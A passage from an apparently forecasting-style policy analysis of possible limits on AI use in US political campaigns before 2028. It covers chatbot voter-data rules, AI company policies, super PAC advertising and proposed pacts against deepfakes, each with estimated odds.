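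A rule could limit how long campaigns keep what voters tell a chatbot, or stop them from passing it to the party. It would have to come before the 2028 primaries, when campaigns could collect such records in bulk. The party with fewer records would gain from a rule, but it may hope to catch up instead of supporting one, and both parties' vendors would object. They could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. Congress has never limited campaigns' use of voter data in this way, so the chance of a federal rule in time is about 2 percent. States have more room to act because they set many of the conditions for giving campaigns voter registration lists.

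**Company policies.** AI companies can change their rules in a day, but campaigns need to know them by autumn 2027, when they choose their software. In the 2026 survey of campaign professionals, most Republicans preferred ChatGPT and most Democrats preferred Claude, so a strict ban by OpenAI alone would mainly affect Republicans, and one by Anthropic alone would mainly affect Democrats. Matching rules would avoid that, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have only about a 10 percent chance of adopting them by the end of 2027.

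Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, objects that the existing rules are arbitrary. A campaign can use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting it. Campaigns can't use the First Amendment to overturn private companies' policies, because it restrains only the government. But consultants told the Post that they expected campaigns to leave more AI ads to super PACs, as they already do with negative ads. Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and keeps their ads in a public library, so people can identify these ads regardless of who pays for them, provided that advertisers tell the truth.

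The parties could make a pact not to fabricate an opponent's words. A voluntary promise raises no free-speech problem, but a candidate can't make one on behalf of outside groups, which paid for most of the advertising in the closest Senate races of 2026. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren addressed this by agreeing that whoever benefited from an outside group's ad would give half its cost to a charity the other side chose. Outside groups largely stayed off television. Democrats would gain more from a similar pact on deepfakes in 2028, and Republicans would object to giving up a tool their opponents have chosen not to use. PolitiFact quoted Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology calling the White House's own AI images "a really normalizing force". That makes it harder each year to persuade Republican candidates to accept such a pact.

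The parties would have to agree on a national pact before the primaries, while neither knows its nominee, and there is about a 3 percent chance that they will. Two Senate candidates could still make their own pact as late as the summer of 2028, and there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that the nominees in at least one race will.
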